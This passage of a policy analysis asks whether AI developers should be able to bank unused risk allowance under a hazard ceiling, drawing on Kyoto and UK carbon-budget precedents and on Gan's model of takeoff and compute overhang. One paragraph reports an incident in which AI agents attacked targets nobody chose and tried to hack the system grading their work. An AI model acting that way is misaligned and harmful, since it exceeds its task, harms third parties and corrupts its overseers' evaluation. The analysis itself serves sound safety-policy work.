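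The limits on old units took effect at once, but the cancellation rule needed ratification. That rule was still not in force in late 2019, when Carbon Market Watch's *Empty Targets* (2019) counted 14.1 billion first-period units still available. The rules agreed at Doha did not settle what would happen to those units after 2020.

AOSIS, the negotiating alliance of small island states, had proposed a stricter rule. A country could use old units only if its new allocation was lower than its recent emissions, and then only for a small share of the difference, provisionally 5%. For example, a country that emitted 1,000 tonnes in 2008 and accepted a limit of 800 tonnes a year for eight years would have a difference of 1,600 tonnes, so it could use 80 old units.

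Unlike savings based on a mistaken hazard rating, Kyoto's surplus was real in that countries had emitted less than their units allowed, though the targets were mistaken. An AI regulator could make both mistakes at once. If it set the first ceiling at 0.1% when the typical developer's risk was estimated at 0.03%, that developer would save 0.07% without any effort, and some of that saving might not be real, because the estimate might be too low.

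An AI regulator could fix the first mistake by copying Kyoto's cancellation rule, but this would work only once. Governments chose 2008 to 2010 as the reference years after those years were over, so no country could raise its emissions to get a larger allocation. If the regulator reset the ceiling every few years to match recent hazard, being cautious now would mean a lower ceiling later. The regulator should therefore make the correction before saving begins, using years that have already ended.

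### Britain's surplus carbon budgets

Britain decides whether to carry a surplus forward each time one arises. Its emissions for 2013 to 2017 were 384 million tonnes, or 14%, below the carbon budget, and ministers could lawfully add the difference to the next budget after consulting the Climate Change Committee. The committee's chairman, Lord Deben, advised against it in *Carry-forward of surplus emissions* because the surplus came very largely from changes in how the EU's carbon market counted emissions and from the after-effects of the recession, not from policy.

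In 2019 the government nevertheless carried over 88 million tonnes, just under a quarter of the unused allowance. Utility Week reported that ministers wanted to hold this amount while officials worked out whether to revise the baseline for calculating the country's emissions, and would release it once they knew they didn't need it. Ministers later told the Committee that they would not use it.

The next budget, for 2018 to 2022, produced a surplus of 391 million tonnes, about a year's worth of British emissions. The Committee attributed roughly half of it to an EU emissions cap that was tighter than expected, and most of the rest to weak economic growth and reduced travel during the pandemic (Gabbatiss, 2024, *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'*). Carrying all of it forward would have enlarged the following budget by a fifth and let emissions rise by as much as 15%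 from their 2022 level. The Committee's advice against this was "unequivocal", and ministers followed it in May 2024 (UK government, *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*).

Parliament allowed surpluses to be carried forward to reward early action, and the Committee held strictly to that purpose by asking what had caused each surplus. An AI regulator could do the same, giving credit when a developer's hazard fell because of better safeguards and refusing it when the assessor had merely changed its method. But the regulator would also need an estimate of what the hazard would have been without the safeguards. If the assessor puts that at 0.05% and the actual hazard at 0.02%, the developer earns a credit of 0.03 percentage points, and either estimate may be wrong. The causes of the British surpluses were much easier to separate, because national statistics record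 economic output and travel.

Case-by-case decisions also give savers little to rely on. A government can plan without knowing whether it may use its surplus because it makes that decision itself, but a developer that gives up revenue this year in the hope of a favourable ruling in five years has much less control.

Ministers held the 88 million tonnes in reserve in case the figures changed, rather than as permission to emit more. This suggests a safer use for a developer's saved allowance. Besides serving as a deposit against breaches, it could cover later corrections to the developer's hazard ratings.

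### Crediting only part of a saving

The simplest remedy is to credit the expected true saving instead of the recorded one. If assessments are right 80% of the time, the regulator would credit 55% of the recorded saving, or 0.044% instead of 0.08%. In the two-year example, this brings the expected total back to exactly 0.19%. The right share to credit depends heavily on the assessor's accuracy.

| Assessments that are right | Average true hazard of a model rated 0.02% | Real part of the 0.08% saving | Share to credit |
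|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.029% | 0.071% | 89% |
| 90% | 0.038% | 0.062% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.056% | 0.044% | 55% |
| 70% | 0.074% | 0.026% | 33% |
| 60% | 0.092% | 0.008% | 10% |

If an assessor's accuracy is below about 56%, models rated low have an average hazard above the ceiling, and the regulator should credit no unused allowance. Nobody can calculate that accuracy from past catastrophes, so the regulator would have to guess it. It should probably guess low, because the errors found in 2026 were mostly dangers that earlier assessments had missed.

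A flat percentage also takes nearly half the savings of a developer whose model really is safe, yet still gives credit to one whose model has exceeded the ceiling. If the largest savings contain the most error, a flat percentage removes too little from them and too much from small ones.

The regulator could instead base the credit on how much the assessors disagree. Suppose three of them, working as in the AI Futures Project's scheme, estimate a model's hazard at 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.07%. The regulator could use the average of 0.043% to check whether the developer kept to the ceiling, but use the highest estimate to decide how much it may save. The developer would then save 0.03% instead of 0.057%. If it gave the most worried assessor good evidence that the hazard was only 0.04%, its saving would double to 0.06%. Unlike a flat percentage, this rewards developers for reducing uncertainty. It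 doesn't protect against errors that all three assessors share, and there would be many of these if they relied on the same tests.

### Re-rating past years

Partial credit relies on what the assessor knows at the time. A regulator could also correct old ratings when new evidence appears, and subtract the difference from the saved allowance. National emissions accounts already work this way. In 2023 Britain added the gas nitrogen trifluoride, and the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* counts it for the whole period from 2018. The ICRP, by contrast, advised against correcting old radiation doses.

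For AI, the corrections could be very large. If new evidence showed that the developer rated at 0.02% a year for five years had really caused 0.2% a year, its savings of 0.31% would become a debt of 0.59%. That equals all the allowance it would ever receive, so to repay it in full, the developer could never cause any risk again. A regulator would be unlikely to enforce this, for the same reasons that make ordinary loans hard to collect. It could more credibly cancel the savings without collecting the debt.

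One objection to re-rating is that it removes the incentive to save, because the amount a developer can keep depends on tests that don't exist yet. A developer could also lose its savings because assessors' opinions changed, without any new evidence about its models.

How much this weakens the incentive depends on how often ratings change. Suppose one low-rated model in five is dangerous and half of those mistakes are discovered before the developer uses its savings. A developer with no special knowledge of its own model then has a 10% chance of losing its savings, which is a much milder deterrent than an immediate cut of 45%. A developer with good reason to trust its rating expects to lose less, while one that suspects its rating is too generous expects to lose more. The incentive should work this way, as long as ratings change only because of evidence about the model. If assessors' methods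 are so unsettled that ratings often jump tenfold, whether a developer keeps its savings depends largely on chance, and the regulator would do better to let unused allowance lapse until the methods are more stable.

Re-rating may do more harm by discouraging developers from looking for mistakes. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and encouraged other companies to do the same. Under a simple re-rating rule, such a search could only reduce a developer's saved allowance, so the developer would be safest not reading its old transcripts.

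The regulator can reverse this incentive by crediting part of a saving at first and more after a thorough check. In the example, it would credit 0.044% at the end of the year. Independent investigators would then search the developer's records, with a 50% chance of exposing the model if it were dangerous. If they found nothing, the chance that the model was dangerous would fall from 20% to 11%, its expected hazard would fall to 0.04%, and the real saving would rise to 0.06%. The regulator could then raise the credit to 0.06%, or to about 0.049% if it writes off the debts of developers that fail the check. A developer that refused the search would keep at most 0.044%, and might reasonably get nothing.

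## Whether saved allowance would be spent in one dangerous step

A regulator can search a developer's records and find that its saved allowance is probably real, but still can't tell how the developer will use it. The developer could use three years of savings to run slightly lighter controls for several years, or to carry out one training run whose risk far exceeds any single year's ceiling.

### Why power companies spread out their savings and AI developers might not

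American power companies used their saved sulphur allowances gradually after the limit tightened in 2000, as Rubin's model predicts when each further cut costs more than the last. A developer that saves allowance to relax expensive safeguards is in a similar position. It will relax the most expensive one first and gain less from each one after that, so it has little reason to relax them all at once. But a developer that wants to get ahead of its rivals may do better with one large advance than with several small ones, because rivals can copy each small advance as it is made.

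*Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries, one of which closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by learning from the other. If companies copied each other at that rate, a developer that made three equal advances at once would lead by three advances. If it made them six months apart, it would lead by about 1.8 after the third, because its rivals would already have copied much of the first two.

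The value of the larger lead depends on how the market rewards it. Under this kind of copying, an advance produces the same total amount of lead over time whether the developer makes it alone or together with other advances. A developer that earns a steady premium for being slightly ahead therefore gains little from bunching its advances. But a developer gains a great deal if it expects a big enough lead to win it most of the market, or to let its models take over its research before competitors' models can take over theirs.

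Gan's model of competing developers suggests that the prize for leadership could be a powerful motive to move fast. Three racing developers get through the transition to very capable AI in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and bearing just part of the danger it creates would lead a developer to refuse that month only if it saved less than 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest of the 8.3 points to competition for the prize.

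This result follows from Gan's assumptions and doesn't measure any real company's behavior, because Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed. Each developer in the model also picks one share of compute for research and never changes it, so the result shows why developers would hurry but not whether they would save up for a single jump.

Compute also limits how fast a developer can use its saved allowance on research. In Gan's calibration, research speed grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so doubling the speed takes four times as much compute. A developer that already uses half its compute for capability research could go only about 1.4 times as fast by using all of it. To go much faster than that, it would need more compute.

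### The compute that builds up during restraint

Restraint can create such a stock, the "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if an international slowdown collapsed. The AI Futures Project considers this risk less important for domestic rules, partly because it expects them to last a much shorter time.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the takeoff about five times as fast. Forethought roughly estimates that a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Forethought adds that developers would have a stock of published algorithms they had been forbidden to use, and that more companies and countries would have enough compute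 to start their own takeoff.

These speeds depend heavily on how much extra compute accelerates research. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, a hundredfold increase in compute makes research only ten times as fast for a model of given capability, compared with 25 times in Forethought's figures. Even at ten times the speed, a year's work would take about five weeks.

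AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the limits and developers can catch up most of the way to where they would otherwise have been. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, developers catch up partway. The model is calibrated so that compute doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for the first 12 months has four times as much when it resumes. It finishes 5.2 months late, having made up more than half of the delay.

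Free saving could cause the sudden change. If unused allowance lapses, a developer with a large stock of idle chips is still limited to this year's ceiling, but a developer that has saved allowance for years may lawfully exceed that ceiling many times over, just when it has the most compute to do so. Forethought is worried about an agreement breaking down, but free saving would allow a similar burst within the rules.

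The company can put the compute to other uses in the meantime. Larsen and Dean, who want companies to disclose how they use their compute, give an example in which a slowdown takes capability research from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and customer use from 19% to 51%. If the company later switched back, its research compute would rise more than threefold at once, and research would run nearly twice as fast under Gan's square-root rule.

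It is unclear how easily a company could switch computing power from customers to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that Anthropic, in a company filing, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to either use. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that leased or dedicated equipment may prove poorly suited to its needs. A developer would also lose revenue by cutting off customers, which makes a burst more expensive but doesn't prevent one.

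Speed may not be dangerous in itself. In Gan's model, a fast advance carries no more step hazard than a slow one, and the developer spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. But Gan warns that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. That seems likely when people have to notice and respond to problems, since a two-week takeoff leaves them almost no time.

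If a regulator limits hazard instead of compute, assessors who recognise that a burst is more dangerous than slow progress can give it a higher rating, so that it uses up more allowance. But they would have to predict how a company would behave at a speed that nobody has seen.

Forethought suggests limiting the hardware that could fuel a sudden advance, by pausing the construction of chips and data centres while letting software advance slowly. It thinks governments would find it easier to allow more hardware later than to destroy existing hardware. However, developers might then have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, instead of large ones that reason in plain language. Forethought leans towards this approach but isn't sure that it is safer.

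### One large step or ten small ones

If the assessor's estimates are right, the number of steps makes no difference to the total risk. Ten steps with a hazard of 0.1% each add up to 1%, the same as one step of 1%. Small steps can add slightly more risk, because the developer keeps its existing models running while it waits between them. For a developer whose models cause a risk of 0.06% a year, nine one-month pauses add 0.045%.

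Small steps become valuable when the estimate may be wrong. Suppose assessors put the total hazard of an advance at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is thirty times higher, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.3 and a 25.9% probability of catastrophe. If the developer makes the whole advance at once, the overall probability of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.995% + 0.1 × 25.9% = 3.5%.

Now suppose the developer divides the advance into ten equal steps. If the estimate is badly wrong, each step carries a 2.96% chance of catastrophe, but there is also a 50% chance after each one that a warning appears and the developer stops for good. The developer goes on to the next step only if it has avoided both a catastrophe and a warning, which has a probability of 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.485. On average it takes 1 + 0.485 + 0.485² + …, or about 1.94 steps, so the risk in the bad case falls from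 25.9% to 1.94 × 2.96% = 5.7%. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.995% + 0.1 × 5.7% = 1.5%.

The benefit depends on the number of steps and on how reliably a warning leads the developer to stop.

| Number of steps | 10% chance of stopping after each | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

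When warnings are good, five steps remove most of the risk that ten would remove, but even ten steps remove only about a quarter of the risk when warnings are poor.

The calculation assumes that the same mistake affects every step, just as a mistaken hazard rating tends to persist from year to year. Persistent errors make savings doubtful, but they also make a warning more useful, because a problem that shows up after step three is probably also present in steps four to ten. If the errors in each step were unrelated, the developer could learn little about the next step from a warning.

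The chance of stopping depends on both whether a warning appears and how the developer responds to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent example. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

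The incident helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down. Small steps can produce this kind of warning because the problem appears while the agents are still too weak to do serious harm. If the same behaviour had first appeared after a much larger advance, it might have caused a disaster before anyone had been warned. But Amodei also notes that people can easily dismiss an incident that hurt nobody, or treat it as one company's failure. If a warning appears 80% of the time and the developer acts on it 60% of the time, the chance of stopping is only 48%.

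False alarms also cause problems. If a developer whose estimates are correct has a 5% chance of a false alarm after each step and stops for good at the first one, it has a 37% chance of never completing its ten steps. In practice it would investigate and perhaps resume, but a company under pressure from rivals might then learn to treat every alarm as false.

A regulator can allow saving and still get much of the benefit of small steps by requiring a new assessment after each withdrawal. A developer with 1% saved could use 0.1%, give assessors a month to examine the result, and then apply for the next 0.1%. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access would help, because the evaluators would not have to learn how the company works each time. The method fails if the advance can't be divided into smaller steps, or if the danger of a new model becomes visible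 only after the developer has built the next one.

### Gan's model of a monthly ceiling

The warning example starts from a fixed advance and leaves out how hazard changes as AI speeds up its own development. Gan's model of risk ceilings includes that acceleration. It covers the transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, as set out in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during this transition.

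Gan keeps the example's full-speed figures of 18 months and a 75% probability of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, split equally between state hazard and step hazard. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger is in the upper half of the capability range. Because AI speeds up research, developers cross that half in the last three months. Monthly hazard therefore climbs from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 by month 18, even though developers gain safety knowledge along the way.

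The ceiling in this model is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined. Gan chose this figure so that slowing down just enough to stay within it would delay the companies by 12 months, roughly the delay the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could tolerate. The ceiling stays constant, whereas the one in the standard example falls by 10% a year, but that fall would make little difference over 18 months.

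At full speed, hazard first exceeds the ceiling at month 13.1. From then on, companies have to slow down and move the freed research compute into safety work. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 64%, because the slowdown adds a year in which companies operate dangerous models. Gan points out that a monthly ceiling limits the total only loosely. Over the 30 months the period may last, a hazard of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77% probability.

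Gan therefore notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability more directly. Banking turns the monthly ceiling into something close to such a budget, but it grows every month, so the maximum probability over 30 months is still 77%.

### What happens when companies can bank

Gan doesn't model banking, but two formulas from the calibration are enough to add it. Capability after t months at full speed is given by

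1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492(e^(0.0578t) − 1),

and the hazard that companies have caused by the time they reach capability F is

H = 1.386(9^F − 1)/8.

The 0.0578 is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every year. The 10 means that research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and the 9 means that an advance of a given size is nine times as dangerous at the end. At month 18, the first formula gives F = 1, and the second then gives H = 1.386, the full-speed total.

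Full-speed development becomes illegal at month 13.1 without banking, but with banking it stays legal until H exceeds 0.0492t, the total allowance issued so far. The table treats the three companies as one.

| Month | Hazard per month | Hazard caused so far | Allowance issued so far | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 13.1 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
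| 15 | 0.103 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 0.366 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 17.3 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The bank of saved allowance grows for 13 months and runs out four months later. At month 16 it still holds 0.31, about 70% of its peak, and the companies use all of that in the next 1.3 months. When the bank runs out, hazard is about 0.49 a month, ten times the ceiling, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe has reached 57%. That probability was 18% at month 13.1, when the companies would have had to slow development if they couldn't bank allowance.

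In this scenario, the companies use up their saved allowance suddenly by continuing their normal development, because each month is so much more dangerous than the one before. No one decides to spend it all on a single step. The companies had developed at full speed from the first day, and saved allowance only because a constant ceiling is very loose while models are still weak. Banking then lets them use that allowance late in the transition, when the AI Futures Project considers slowing down most valuable.

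The companies also cannot get back under the ceiling quickly once the bank is empty. If they stop advancing at month 17.3, step hazard ends, but the models they already operate still create a hazard of about 0.24 a month, five times the ceiling. Gan notes that no pace of development, however slow, can comply in such a case. Even if the companies moved all their capability-research compute into safety research, they would need more than eight months to bring that hazard down to the ceiling. Meanwhile, the existing models would add a hazard of about 1.05, roughly twice the 0.54 from finishing the transition at full speed.

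That comparison assumes, as Gan does, that the danger ends when the transition does. It also leaves out the option of switching the AI models off, which would let the companies avoid the choice. But it is consistent with Gan's results on when a pause is worthwhile. At the usual rate of safety research, a pause reduces total hazard only if it begins before month 15.9, or before month 16.7 if the companies move their research compute into safety. Free saving therefore lets the companies lawfully continue past the point when a pause would help.

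A peak cap of three times the ceiling would stop full-speed development at month 15.7, just before that date. The companies would still have about 0.35 of saved allowance, which they could use to pause safely instead of continuing at full speed. During a pause, their existing models would create a hazard of 0.074 a month, which is above the ceiling, but the savings could easily cover it. Safety research would bring the hazard back below the ceiling in about two months.

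The tenfold peak depends on how steeply danger rises with capability. If an advance of a given size were equally dangerous at every level of capability, with the same total and ceiling, the bank would run out at about month 15.6, when hazard was about three times the ceiling. The 75% probability affects the timing less. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover at 25% by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the probability were 25% and the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, the bank would still run out at month 17.3 with hazard at ten times the ceiling, but the probability of catastrophe by then would be 16% instead of 57%.

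### A year of safety research first

The same model includes a much safer way to use the time, which Gan calls learn-then-replay. Companies stop advancing for the first 12 months and put all their compute into safety research, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Because their compute has quadrupled by then, they need only 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%, and they put the rest into safety.

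How well this works depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan starts from a figure fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, in which a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Learn-then-replay keeps hazard below the ceiling throughout if actual productivity is at least 69% of that figure, a threshold Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at that bound and 2% at the full fitted figure.

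Two groups of companies could obey the same monthly ceiling, without saving any allowance, and face very different risks. The probability of catastrophe is about 64% for a group that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and 2% for one that spends the first year on safety research. This difference comes from learning before the dangerous models exist, and it is much larger than any the rules on saving could produce by themselves.

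These careful companies would also build up a large bank if the rules allowed it. Over 30 months they would receive 1.48 of allowance and, at the productivity bound, use only about 0.08. The remaining 1.4 is slightly more than the hazard of the entire full-speed race. They would not need it, because safety research would already have made their models safe enough to stay under the ceiling.

A small bank might help with a less demanding version of the plan, in which companies do the year of safety research but then return to their usual 5% share for safety, leaving most of the spare compute for customers. At the fitted productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 9%. Hazard exceeds the ceiling only in about the last week, when it peaks at about 1.4 times the ceiling. That week would make the plan illegal without banking, but the companies could cover the excess with a tiny part of their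 saved allowance.

However, Gan also finds a plan that needs no banking. The companies do safety research for only 7.5 months, then keep 40% of their compute on safety and 39% on customers. They stay within the ceiling, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Over five years, customers lose 4.1% of the value of their services, compared with 4.7% under the plan that needs banking and 13% when all the spare compute goes to safety. In this scenario, a company that knows how productive safety research is can avoid the last-minute breach by planning ahead.

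Learning first works this well only if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, even the version that puts all spare compute into safety needs safety research to be about 7% more productive than the fitted figure. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. But no 12-month pause would then keep hazard within Gan's ceiling if the safety share afterwards were the usual 5%.

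Waiting also adds risk, because existing models remain dangerous while companies hold back. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would delay the end of the transition by a year and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Waiting a year at the start is relatively safe, since the first model's state hazard in Gan's calibration is only 0.0024 a month. By month 17.3 the state hazard is a hundred times higher, so waiting a month between two steps would add more danger than many of the steps themselves.

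The banking results depend on inputs that Gan describes as "judgments, not estimates", so a regulator shouldn't rely on month 17.3 or on a peak of exactly ten times the ceiling. The more general result assumes only that hazard starts well below the ceiling and then rises faster and faster. Under those conditions, companies that continue as usual will save allowance while their models are weak and use most of it within a short time when their models are most dangerous.
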